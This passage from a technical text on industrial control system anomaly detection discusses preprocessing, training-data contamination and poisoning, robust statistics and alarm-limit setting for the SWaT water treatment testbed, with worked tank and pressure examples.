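Dropping signals that never change is routine, because a model can't learn anything from them and some scaling formulas divide by a signal's spread, which is zero in this case. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) removed seven constant columns from SWaT, all of them pump signals. These signals were also constant during the attacks, so removing them lost no information in that experiment. A utility can't check in advance whether a signal will stay constant during future attacks, and an attacker could switch on an idle pump. A separate rule can monitor the dropped signals by raising an alarm if any of them changes.

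The order of the steps also matters. In the earlier example of a meter on a filter-wash line, an ordinary weekly wash lay about 22 standard deviations above the mean. A routine that deletes outliers removes every wash, so the meter's remaining readings are all zero. The next routine then drops the meter as a constant signal. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they remove the wash and its only sensor from the data.

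Some engineers also drop signals that nearly duplicate others. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) describes a small detector for water treatment whose designers started with SWaT's 51 signals, removed those with a correlation above 0.9 to another signal, and kept ten after further selection. Perales Gómez and colleagues, however, consider such correlation desirable in a plant because its devices depend on one another. In SWaT, the signals of an ultraviolet lamp and of the pump that moves the treated water onward have a correlation of 99.99%. If the lamp goes off while the pump runs, the two signals together show this at once, whereas the pump's signal alone looks normal. A small model may not have room for all 51 signals, but dropping near-duplicates is a questionable way to reduce them.

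Cutting start-up periods keeps the tank's lower boundary useful, but restarts then need the separate baseline described earlier.

### Scaling

Scaling converts pressures, levels and flows to comparable ranges so that the signals with the largest numbers don't dominate the model. Min-max scaling subtracts the signal's minimum and divides by its range. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Neither changes which readings lie outside a limit, as long as engineers use the same constants for the training record, the limit and the live data.

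A single bad value can distort those constants. If a faulty sensor once reported 500 cm, min-max scaling squeezes the tank's normal range of 49 to 82 cm into 7% of the scale, so real differences within that range may have little effect on a model. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that both common methods suppress the extreme values many detectors rely on, and suggests using the median and the median absolute deviation instead. A stray reading of 500 cm barely changes these, but they fail on the filter-wash meter because its median absolute deviation is zero.

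Scaling the test data by its own mean and standard deviation is a more serious problem because it can hide attacks. In the earlier attack that moved the tank's set values to 60 and 70 cm, the mean level stayed the same and only the spread shrank. If engineers standardise each period separately, the normal and attack levels have exactly the same distribution, and only the faster cycle still reveals the attack. If an attacker instead adds 5 cm to every reading, standardising removes the change completely.

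Scaling the test data by its own mean and variance can still raise a detector's score on SWaT considerably. Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, tested a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. Its F1 score was 0.2 to 0.3 when they scaled the test data with the training record's mean and variance, and almost 0.8 when they used the test data's own. They suggest that for this detector, changes relative to the long-term trend matter more than absolute values. Their neural network did better with the training statistics. Perales Gómez and colleagues call it a methodological error to scale the test data by its own statistics. They are right for a deployed detector, because the mean of a four-day test record isn't known until the four days are over. But the gap between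 the two scores suggests that the plant's normal levels had moved between the two recordings.

The effect is usually smaller. *Cluster-Aware Causal Mixer for Online Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) compares two versions of a rival detector, SensitiveHUE, with and without a normalisation step that uses the entire test set. Without this step, the F1 score on SWaT fell from 0.911 to 0.874. It also fell on four of the other five datasets and rose on the remaining one. *AnomaMind* (2026) still normalises each complete test split independently.

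Scaling each short window of data by its own statistics also removes the absolute level. *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025) compared three such methods with leaving the windows unscaled, which ranked best in most experiments.

In *A Multi-Step Comparative Framework for Anomaly Detection in IoT Data Streams*, Al-Qudah and AlMahamid (2025) varied scaling, transformation and signal selection across three kinds of model. They fitted every scaling constant on training data only, as a plant would have to. Their data came from network traffic, and about 94% of the test records were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 0.971. Their autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data, never scored that high. The clearest result was the fall in the autoencoder's score from about 0.97 to 0.67 when signal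 selection left it only one signal. The smaller differences between scores mean little for a plant, where attacks are rare.

### An odd reading before anyone has looked at it

Suppose the tank's training record contains eight minutes at 95 cm, early on a Tuesday morning. The sensor may have stuck. An operator may have filled the tank higher than usual before maintenance, or an intruder may have been trying out a new set value. The reading is the same in each case, and the right treatment is different:

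| Cause | If the engineers delete the readings | If they keep them as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The upper boundary stays at 84 cm, but nobody repairs the sensor | The boundary rises to 97 cm for no good reason |
| Rare normal event | The next one raises a false alarm | The boundary rightly covers it |
| Attack | The trace of the attack disappears | The same attack raises no alarm next time |

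An automatic rule chooses a column without knowing the row.

There is still a strong case for some cleaning. A reading of 500 cm is impossible in a tank that overflows at 120 cm, and if it stayed in the record as the highest level, it would set the upper boundary too high for any overflow to cross. *Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System* (2023) presents a detector whose second phase learns from cleaned SWaT data, described as "arguably a true representation of the normal operations". That can be true if the cleaning removed only faults and disturbances, but not if it also removed rare normal events.

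Keeping the raw record and adding flags addresses most of both concerns. The engineers leave every value in place and mark it in a separate column as impossible, missing, part of a start-up or unexplained. They can then leave flagged readings out of the calculation and put them back later if an operator recognises the event. They can also compute the boundary with and without the flagged readings. If eight minutes of data move it from 84 to 97 cm, they should call whoever was on shift to ask what happened. Flagging takes more storage and work than deletion, and somebody has to follow up the unexplained readings, because otherwise they stay out of the calculation as if they had been deleted.

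### What SWaT studies leave out

SWaT's 2015 recording covers seven days of normal operation followed by four days with attacks. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) left out roughly the first 22 hours, when the plant was still settling after being switched on. They also excluded seven of the 51 signals because they did not follow the patterns in the training record. They describe both steps as common practice and list earlier studies that took them.

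Studies differ considerably in how they clean the data. Perales Gómez and colleagues removed the first 100,000 seconds, almost 28 hours, because one chemical sensor took that long to stabilise. They criticise two other studies for cutting only 16,000 and 21,600 readings, and five for not mentioning the warm-up. *PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) kept all 51 signals, while *An Attention-Based Deep Generative Model for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2024) kept 40. *ShaTS* (2025) reports that its SWaT data had no noise or missing values and needed no cleaning.

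Leaving out the warm-up data is defensible, but a low false alarm rate then applies only to a plant that has been running for about a day. A utility that restarts a stage after each repair should expect more false alarms than the study reports.

The seven irregular signals are a bigger concern, because the researchers could recognise them only by looking at the later data. Kravchik and Shabtai recommend comparing the training data with the later data when both are available, since signals that shift would otherwise cause many false alarms. A utility setting its boundaries has no later data, so they suggest comparing the first half of the training record with the second and repeating the check once the detector is in use. This is workable but finds only signals that have already shifted.

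*A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets* (2020) measured how widespread the shifts are. Turrin, Erba and colleagues compared each sensor's readings in the training record with its readings in the test recording, after removing the rows labelled as attacks. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the training readings and 70% of the test readings lie below some value, the statistic is at least 0.3. A sensor passed if its statistic was below 0.20 and the difference was not statistically significant.

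| Dataset | Sensors that passed | Passed when comparing equal pump and valve states |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| WADI | 69 of 84 | 18 of 84 |
| BATADAL (simulated) | 30 of 31 | 10 of 31 |

The last column uses an average that weights brief and long states equally, so it may be too pessimistic. The first result still casts doubt on the second premise, because a week of supposedly normal data did not show how most of SWaT's sensors would behave over the next four days. The attacks probably caused part of the shift. Turrin and colleagues observed that the plant stays unstable for a long time after an attack, and the dataset labels that recovery as normal.

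The choice of measure also affects which signals count as shifted. Kravchik and Shabtai found that the K-S statistic was high for one chemical sensor even though its distribution had kept its shape and moved only slightly. Relying on that statistic would have meant discarding a usable sensor. They preferred the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, which correctly showed that the distributions were close.

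Turrin and colleagues advise considering whether to remove sensors that shift, since they could raise false alarms. Applied strictly to SWaT, this would leave six sensors. Removing sensors also creates blind spots. In the *MADICS* study, Perales Gómez and colleagues dropped continuous signals with a K-S statistic above 0.25, and the chemical sensors had the highest values. Their detector then did badly on four attacks aimed at chemical sensors it no longer used. They explain that these attacks should have affected other sensors too, but failures in the plant prevented it. Their headline result of 23 out of 28 attacks detected excludes these four, along with nine that had no physical effect or did not work as intended. With the four included, the result would be 23 out of 32.

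At least some of these attacks were detectable. The neural network in *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (Shalyga, Filonov and Lavrentyev, 2018) flagged 95% of the readings during an attack on a water-quality sensor in the second treatment stage. Of two attacks on another chemical sensor, it flagged 97% of the readings in one and none in the other. For simple detectors, Wolsing and colleagues suggest a less drastic option, in which someone who knows the process adjusts the limits of an irregular signal by hand. A wide limit on a chemical sensor would miss subtle tampering but still catch a value far outside the normal range.

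### The same steps in training and in use

The live system has to process each new reading the same way the engineers processed the training record, with the same averaging window, sampling rate and treatment of gaps. This rules out any step that needs future data. Scaling constants should come from the training record alone and stay fixed until the engineers retrain the system. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) describes a detector whose designers fitted the scaling bounds once on baseline data and froze them during operation.

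The engineers also need a log of every deletion, with the signal, the times, the rule or person responsible, the suspected cause and the effect on the boundary. For the tank, one entry might read, "level, Tuesday 03:10 to 03:18, 95 cm, cause unknown, excluded, upper boundary 84 instead of 97." Without this log, nobody can later tell whether the normal range is narrow because the process varies little or because much of the data was deleted. Ozbek and colleagues point out that training data can pass through historian exports, alarm logs, operators' notes and automatic preprocessing, and that errors can enter at any stage.

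According to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021), almost none of the research papers using SWaT stated which version they had used. SUTD, which runs SWaT, lists recordings from December 2015 to March 2026 in its *Summary of available datasets*. Versions can differ in how much data has been removed. Turrin and colleagues note that the newer edition of WADI covers the same run as the older one but has about 35% fewer rows.

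Finally, the engineers should count false alarms on the raw record, leaving out only readings they have traced to a fault or an attack. In the pressure example, no reading in the cleaned record lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, so none can cross a limit at 2.64. The cleaned data would show no false alarms, while the running plant would produce twelve a day.

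## Attack data in the training record

A training record can pass every cleaning step and still contain an unnoticed attack. The detector then learns the attack as part of normal operation, and the second premise fails without leaving a gap or an impossible value for anyone to investigate. Contamination is attack or fault data that engineers treat as normal, for whatever reason. Poisoning is contamination that an attacker causes deliberately.

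### How it gets there

Engineers usually train on a stretch of historian data with known incidents removed, so an attack that raised no alarm at the time stays in. Ordinary faults get in the same way. Donné, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, list scarce labels, imperfect maintenance logs and early damage that nobody has detected yet as causes.

Even when engineers know about an attack, they may delete the wrong hour of data. Suppose the incident log records that someone overfilled the tank between 02:00 and 03:00 local time, but the historian stores universal time, which is five hours ahead. Deleting the historian's rows from 02:00 to 03:00 removes an hour of normal data and leaves the attack in place. Ozbek and colleagues list misaligned time windows as a source of contamination, along with missing labels and careless merging of exported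 files.

An intruder who was in the plant before the recording began may have affected all of it. If the intruder had already moved the tank's set values from 50 and 80 cm to 60 and 70 cm, the recorded level would run from about 59 to 72 cm. The detector would raise no alarm while the altered settings remained, but would raise one when an operator corrected them.

An intruder with access to the historian can also change stored values without affecting the process. The operators' screens would still show true readings, and only the engineers who later learned a baseline from the record would get false ones.

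When a baseline is retrained automatically, any abnormal data that the old baseline failed to flag becomes part of the new one. An attacker can exploit this, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) shows that deliberate poisoning can get past many common filters for training data.

Even public test data aren't always clean. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports that 122 of the 259 series in a widely used Yahoo collection have anomalies in the part meant for training. According to the same paper, a few bad readings can spoil many windows, the short stretches of data that some detectors judge as a whole. If 1% of readings are bad and scattered at random, about 26% of 30-reading windows contain at least one bad reading.

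### What a few attack readings do to a boundary

The feed pressure from the previous section averages 4 bar with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, so limits three standard deviations from the mean lie at 3.7 and 4.3 bar. Now suppose an attacker replaced 5% of the readings with a constant 5 bar, which is ten standard deviations too high. In a four-week record, 5% is about 34 hours. If p is the share of false readings and d their distance from the true mean, both results in units of the original standard deviation are:

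shift of the mean = p × d

new standard deviation = √[(1 − p) × (1 + p × d²)]

With p = 0.05 and d = 10, the mean rises by 0.5 and the standard deviation grows from 1 to about 2.4. This raises the upper limit from 3 to about 7.7, or from 4.3 to 4.77 bar. The lower limit drops from 3.7 to 3.33 bar, even though every false reading was high. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2024), in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, found a similar effect in data from household electricity meters, where falsely low readings during training widened both the lower and upper thresholds.

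When false readings of 5 bar make up 5% of the training record, they raise the upper limit but still lie above it. At 10%, the limit is 5.04 bar and the false readings fall below it. This is called masking, in which outliers distort the fitted mean and standard deviation so much that a test based on those values no longer detects the outliers. Once a constant false value makes up 10% of the record, a three-standard-deviation rule can't flag it, however extreme it is, because the limit grows as fast as the value.

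Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example with five length measurements: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is then only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, below their usual cutoff of 2.5. Its score is 1,277.5 when the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) replace the mean and standard deviation.

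The table below compares the two methods on the contaminated pressure record. The MAD is converted to the scale of the standard deviation.

| Share of readings at 5 bar | Limits from mean and standard deviation (bar) | Limits from median and MAD (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.70 and 4.30 | 3.70 and 4.30 |
| 1% | 3.59 and 4.43 | 3.70 and 4.30 |
| 5% | 3.33 and 4.77 | 3.69 and 4.33 |
| 10% | 3.16 and 5.04 | 3.67 and 4.36 |
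| 40% | 2.91 and 5.89 | 3.23 and 4.96 |

Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, or breakdown value, which is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean and the standard deviation it is effectively 0%, because one sufficiently extreme reading is enough. The same is true of the highest and lowest readings, which set the tank's boundary values. For the median and the MAD it is about 50%, the highest possible, because the clean data have to be in the majority.

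A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee useful limits. At 40% contamination, the median and MAD have not broken down, but the upper limit computed from them has risen to 4.96 bar.

Robust limits also raise more false alarms when the training record is clean. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee compared ways of learning thresholds from the electricity use of 200 Texas houses. After training on clean data, the method that best resisted contamination, which gives distant points little weight, raised a false alarm every 115.5 days on average, compared with every 364 days for ordinary methods. They argue that the extra false alarms are a serious drawback because most records probably contain no attack, so the protection is seldom needed. The Huber loss, a compromise, averaged 314 days between false alarms but gave poor protection against contamination.

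### Robust limits for several signals

Masking also affects detectors that combine signals. A common measure of how unusual a set of simultaneous readings is, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how the signals normally vary together:

distance = √[(x − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the vector of readings, μ is the vector of their usual means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each signal varies and how each pair varies together. The ordinary estimates of μ and Σ have a breakdown point of 0%, so a few attack rows can make the computed distances of all attack rows small.

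The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimates μ and Σ from the most tightly packed part of the record. The engineer chooses a number h, at least half the number of rows, and the method searches for the h rows whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much space the data fill. The method uses the mean of those rows as μ. It scales up their covariance matrix to get Σ, because the most tightly packed rows vary less than the whole record. With only one signal, it searches for the h readings with the smallest variance.

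No computer could try every subset of a long record, so practical versions search for a good one. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, describe the main steps of FastMCD:

1. Draw a few rows at random, one more than the number of signals, and compute their mean and covariance matrix.
2. Measure the distance of every row in the record from that mean, and keep the h nearest.
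3. Compute a new mean and covariance matrix from those h rows, then repeat the second step until the determinant stops shrinking. It can never grow.
4. Start again from many other random draws and keep the result with the smallest determinant.

Starting with a few rows helps because three rows are much more likely to be free of attack data than half the record is.

Hubert and colleagues tried the method on 59 Italian wines. With two chemical measurements per wine, the ordinary distances showed three mild outliers, while the MCD showed eight clear ones. The ordinary estimate also gave the two measurements a correlation of −0.37, but this came entirely from the outliers, and the correlation among most of the wines was close to zero.

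The choice of h is a trade-off between resistance to attack data and precision. When h is half the rows, the breakdown point is near 50%, but for two signals the estimated variances are 6% as efficient as the ordinary ones on clean normal data. The engineers would need about 17 times as much data for the same precision. Raising h to three-quarters of the rows increases the efficiency to 26% and lowers the breakdown point to about 25%. With h at half the rows, a second pass that recomputes the estimates from every row within a cutoff raises the efficiency from 6% to 45.5%.

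Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend methods other than the MCD for more than about 20 signals, and SWaT has 51. The MCD may also leave out the rows from a plant's weekly filter wash, just as the MAD ignores them.

### Eleven detectors on contaminated SWaT data

Ozbek and colleagues tested how eleven detectors cope with contamination when they learn only from supposedly normal SWaT data. They contaminated the training record in three ways:

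- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack rows and treats them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack rows closest to the average normal row.
- Feature noise adds small random errors to some normal rows.

The amount of attack data was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. For most detectors, 1% meant drawing about 2,800 attack rows, or three-quarters of an hour of data at one row a second. Three random seeds for each combination gave 396 contaminated runs to compare with 33 clean ones.

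The main score for the detectors was F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. For example, a twelfth detector, which was excluded, found 92% of the attack rows, but only 11% of its alarms were correct, so its F1 score was 0.20. Raising an alarm at every row would have scored about 0.22, because 12% of the rows were attacks.

| Detector | What it uses to judge new data | F1 after clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
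|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reproducing 30 rows in sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How densely training rows surround it | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to ten nearby training rows | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reproducing a single row | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training row | 0.848 | 0.648 |
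| One-class support vector machine | Side of a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error after keeping only the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based detector | How rare each signal's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from the main clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
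| Minimum covariance determinant | Robust distance from the centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

At 1% random injection, the local outlier factor's score fell from 0.876 to about 0.40, and that of the LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that learns sequences, fell from 0.881 to about 0.44. The nearest-neighbour and angle-based detectors scored 0.34 and 0.31. In their worst conditions, the nearest-neighbour, angle-based and local outlier factor detectors scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than raising an alarm on every row. The isolation forest's score did not fall, but the detector missed 42% of the attack rows even after training on clean data.

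The detectors that degraded most score each row by comparing it with a few similar training rows, so a few examples of an attack are enough to make that attack look normal. PCA and the histograms summarise the whole record, in which 1% of the rows has little weight. Similarity-targeted injection generally did less harm at low amounts but badly degraded several neighbour-based detectors at 10%. Feature noise had little effect, though Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise strength.

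The experiment probably exaggerates the damage to neighbour-based detectors. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the rows at random, so a test row could come from the same attack as an injected row, perhaps a second later. The test therefore represents an attacker who repeats an attack almost exactly. For the LSTM autoencoder, they took the injected rows from the same random split but tested on the second half of the attack period, so some injected rows were probably also in the test data. *AdaTrendLike* (2026) handles this overlap better by scoring contaminated detectors twice, once with the injected anomalies still in the test data and once without them.

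The experiment also favours the detectors too much, because Ozbek and colleagues set each threshold using clean data with correctly labelled attacks, even when the training data were contaminated. A utility that could label attacks so well would have removed them from its training record. Bommireddy and colleagues set the threshold without attack labels, at the 99th percentile of the scores on held-out validation data. If 5% of the validation windows were unnoticed attacks with the highest scores, four-fifths of them would fall below that threshold.

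The results come from one plant, and the injected data were attack rows that SWaT's organisers had recorded, which nobody had optimised to do the most harm. The breakdown point describes the worst possible contamination, which may explain why PCA lost less performance than the MCD even though ordinary PCA has a breakdown point of 0%. The MCD also had to handle 44 signals, more than twice the number its developers recommend, and Ozbek and colleagues did not tune it as they tuned PCA. The experiment is good evidence that a high score after clean training doesn't predict resistance to contamination, but weak evidence for choosing PCA at another plant.

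### Voting among time slices

If an attack was brief, most of the record is free of it. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues used this to clean training data for detectors of malicious network traffic. They divided 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. All 100 models then labeled every packet in another 100 hours of traffic as normal or abnormal. The final training data excluded packets that too many models had labeled abnormal.

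On three web servers, a detector called Anagram found no attack packets when it was trained on the uncleaned data. When it was trained on data cleaned by voting, it found all of them, and its false alarm rate rose from at most 0.07% to at most 0.34%. Another detector, Payl, also found more attacks on every server after the cleaning, but on one of them its false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 6.6%. Cretu and colleagues chose the voting threshold that gave the best detection, which a site can't do without known attacks to test against.

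For the tank, the engineers could train one model on each of the 28 days and combine the results by voting. The unexplained eight minutes at 95 cm on a Tuesday would appear in only one model's training data, so the other 27 would classify those readings as abnormal. However, a weekly filter wash would appear in the data for only four models, so the other 24 would classify it as abnormal too. Training each model on a week of data would include a wash in every model's data but leave only four models to vote.

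The method also fails if the attack lasts throughout the recording. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack into every slice, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They proposed that sites share models of abnormal traffic, reasoning that an attacker would struggle to target every site at the same time. That assumption looks less safe for water utilities after July 2026, when attackers hit many of them at once. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, the same group studied how to automate calibration and maintenance.

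### Robust PCA and its successors

Another approach keeps the suspect data but limits their influence. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, developed a defence for PCA detectors that monitor traffic on large networks. Ordinary PCA finds the directions of greatest variance in the data, so a few extreme rows can pull those directions towards themselves. ANTIDOTE instead finds the directions of greatest median absolute deviation (MAD). It also sets its alarm threshold from the median and MAD of the residuals.

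*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports tests on 2004 traffic from Abilene, a US research network. ANTIDOTE, a robust version of PCA, performed slightly worse than ordinary PCA after clean training but was already better at 5% contamination. At any given level of contamination, it missed roughly half as many attacks. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later summary, also reports that ANTIDOTE had a much lower false-positive rate after poisoning.

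These results come mainly from two consecutive weeks, which Nelson chose because ordinary PCA worked best on them. Over the full six months, the traffic changed so much that ordinary PCA often performed poorly even without contamination. A water plant is more repetitive, but the readings of most SWaT sensors also shifted between the two recordings, and a robust estimate can't correct for that.

Later methods apply similar ideas to neural networks. Some repeatedly remove the training samples that fit worst, and others give them less weight, as *CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) does for industrial time series. *COMET* (2026) reports that its detector remained robust on four of five datasets with up to 25% of the training steps contaminated. The added anomalies were sparse, varied and mostly three standard deviations in size, so the test provides little evidence of how the detector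 would handle an intruder who repeats one large change.

Donné and colleagues compared several such methods on data from computer servers, truck air systems, ship propulsion and bearings. The methods often did better than a plain autoencoder, especially on time series, but none was consistently the best. Gradual weighting seemed to suit slow wear, while removing samples seemed to suit sudden failures. The methods also need far more computing than a plain autoencoder. One of them trains 12 to 50 autoencoders, depending on its settings.

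On the truck data, the removal method still performed well at 46% contamination. However, Donné and colleagues raised the contamination by discarding normal samples, and going from the original 1.7% to 46% would leave only about 2% of those samples. Some of the other methods' decline may therefore come from having too little normal data. Among the servers, the share of anomalies did not predict well how much performance fell. An autoencoder's performance tended to fall more when the anomalies were spread out than when they were close together, but the correlation was only 0.40.

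### Checking where the data came from

None of these methods can distinguish an attack that lasted throughout the recording from normal operation, so finding one takes evidence from outside the record. Engineers can compare the controller's program and set values with a known good copy before and after recording, which the FBI and EPA recommended in July 2026. They can also store a read-only copy of the readings as they leave the controller and compare it with the historian's version. Using one clock for the controller, the historian and the incident log prevents the five-hour error. These measures take staff time and storage, and it may be too late to apply them to an old record.

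Thoroughly checking just part of the record may help. Donné and colleagues tested one method, READ, both without labels and with labels confirming that 5% of the clean training data was normal. Averaged over the server, truck and ship data, READ ranked last without the labels and first with them. The test covered only one method and included no data from a water plant. In a four-week record, 5% is about 34 hours, which an engineer could check against operators' notes, maintenance records and a few manual measurements.

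## Setting boundary values for a single signal

The tank's boundary values of 47 and 84 cm lie 2 cm beyond the recorded range, a margin that has so far been a guess. The third premise, that engineers can set boundaries that raise few false alarms, depends on calculating that margin instead. The common methods rest on different assumptions about the data and give very different limits for the tank. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the water has no ripples and the valve reacts instantly, so the level spends equal time at every height between 50 and 80 cm.

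### Mean and standard deviation

The oldest method places the limits a fixed number of standard deviations, k, from the mean:

boundary values = mean ± k × standard deviation

Control charts usually use k = 3. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, describe how manufacturers use these charts in phases. In Phase I, engineers examine past data, investigate odd points, decide what normal operation looks like and compute the limits. In Phase II, they compare new readings with those limits and investigate any that fall outside. Zwetsloot and colleagues add a Phase 0 for choosing and checking the data and a Phase III for maintaining the limits. They also quote Harold Dodge, a colleague of Shewhart, who described statistical quality control as "90% engineering and 10% statistics".

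The share of normal readings that fall outside limits set k standard deviations from the mean depends on the data's distribution. For any distribution, it is at most 1/k², or about 11% when k = 3. For a normal distribution with k = 3, it is 0.27%, half on each side. NIST calls the customary rate of about two in a thousand purely arbitrary and says the choice depends on how much risk the managers will accept.

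For the tank, k = 3 gives the limits of 39 and 91 cm calculated earlier. No normal reading crosses them, because evenly spread data never lie more than 1.73 standard deviations from the mean. Setting k to 2 would give 47.7 and 82.3 cm, still with no false alarms. With k = 3, the level must therefore move almost 9 cm further before it triggers an alarm. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise that when data don't follow a bell curve, limits based on probabilities usually detect changes better.

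Estimating the standard deviation from the changes between neighbouring readings can cause a worse error. Charts of single readings often use this method, dividing the average change by 1.128, which works if successive readings are independent. The tank's level changes by only 1.33 cm a minute on average, so at one reading a minute the estimate is 1.2 cm instead of 8.7 cm. The limits are then 61.5 and 68.5 cm, and about three-quarters of normal readings would raise an alarm.

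### Quantiles

Engineers can avoid assuming a shape by sorting the readings and choosing limits that leave a set share, α, outside:

lower boundary = α/2 quantile

upper boundary = (1 − α/2) quantile

This method assumes that future normal readings will follow the same distribution as the record. With α = 1%, the tank's limits are 50.15 and 79.85 cm. Some normal readings will always fall outside these limits, even when the process runs as usual. At one reading a second, 1% is 864 readings a day. They come in 64 short bursts, because the level reaches the top and bottom of its range once each in every 45-minute cycle.

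A smaller α reduces false alarms but requires a longer record. If 0.135% of readings exceed a limit, engineers need about 740 independent readings to expect even one beyond it.

The threshold often depends on only a few values. Bommireddy and colleagues set their SWaT threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from 1,387 validation windows, so only about 14 scores lay above it. Some of the detectors they compare against use the highest validation score instead, so a single odd window can set the threshold.

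A very high quantile also misses more attacks. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026), a study of a neural network detector, found that very conservative thresholds gave high precision but lower recall. A threshold chosen on validation data gave a better balance between the two than a fixed high percentile, though a utility would need labelled attacks to measure that balance.

### The observed range plus a margin

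Another method, which the MinMax detector uses, takes the lowest and highest recorded values and adds a margin in proportion to the distance between them:

lower boundary = minimum − m × (maximum − minimum)

upper boundary = maximum + m × (maximum − minimum)

*Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?* by Wolsing and colleagues uses m = 0.5, which makes the allowed range twice as wide as the recorded one and gives boundaries of 35 and 95 cm for the tank. They call this choice "highly opportunistic", but as described earlier, MinMax worked well on SWaT with most settings. In *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, Wolsing (2026) found that MinMax's F1 score changed little between m = 0.3 and m = 2.5 (0.6 to 5 times the default) and dropped sharply only below m = 0.3. The original 2 cm margin on the tank, about 6% of its recorded range,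 seems small by comparison, although the tank is also steadier than most of SWaT.

Without a margin, the method can do little better than random guessing. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, raised an alarm whenever any signal left its recorded range. On SWaT, this gave an F1 of 0.231, compared with 0.218 for random guessing. Wolsing and colleagues scored 0.78 with their margin, but they also left out the seven irregular signals, while Sarfraz and colleagues kept all 51. On WADI with 127 signals, the range test matched random guessing at 0.101. On a version with 112 signals, it scored 0.465, but that version also labels fewer rows as attacks, so the dropped signals may not explain the whole difference.

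The method assumes that the record contains nearly the full normal range and no extreme values outside it. If the tank's start-ups stay in the record, the limits become −41 and 123 cm, and the tank could run dry or overflow without an alarm.

The formula also gives odd limits for valves and pumps. If a valve's recorded states are 0 for closed and 1 for open, its limits are −0.5 and 1.5, so both states are always within them.

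### Three limits on the same tank

Suppose the valve sticks open when the level reaches 80 cm and the pump keeps running, so the water rises 2 cm a minute.

| Method | Boundary values (cm) | Normal readings outside, per day at one a second | Warning before the tank overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 3 standard deviations | 39 and 91 | 0 | 14.5 minutes |
| Range plus half the range on each side | 35 and 95 | 0 | 12.5 minutes |
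| 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles | 50.15 and 79.85 | 864 | 20 minutes |

All three upper limits are below the overflow level of 120 cm and the 100 cm that the next treatment stage can tolerate. The alarm must also leave staff enough time to respond. If somebody needs 15 minutes to reach the valve and close it by hand, the water rises 30 cm in that time, so the alarm has to come at 90 cm or lower to prevent an overflow. The limits of 91 and 95 cm would then be too high. The quantile limit would be low enough, but it causes 64 bursts of false alarms a day, and operators will probably stop responding to them.

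The lower limits have a similar problem. The next stage needs a level of at least 40 cm, so the feed pressure could become unsteady before the level fell to 39 or 35 cm.

None of the three formulas accounts for what the equipment can withstand or how fast people can act. The engineers can calculate a second limit by working backwards from the overflow level, then use whichever limit is tighter. For this tank, 90 cm gives the full 15 minutes and raises no false alarms. If the tighter limit had fallen inside the normal range, no boundary could have both given enough time and avoided false alarms, and the plant would have needed a faster way to close the valve.

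### Rare peaks

Some signals have rare but normal peaks, such as the pressure surge when a pump stops. Four weeks of data don't show how high the largest surge in a year will be. Extreme value theory estimates this from the smaller peaks in the record:

1. Choose a starting level u that only 1% or 2% of readings exceed.
2. Subtract u from each reading above it to get the excesses.
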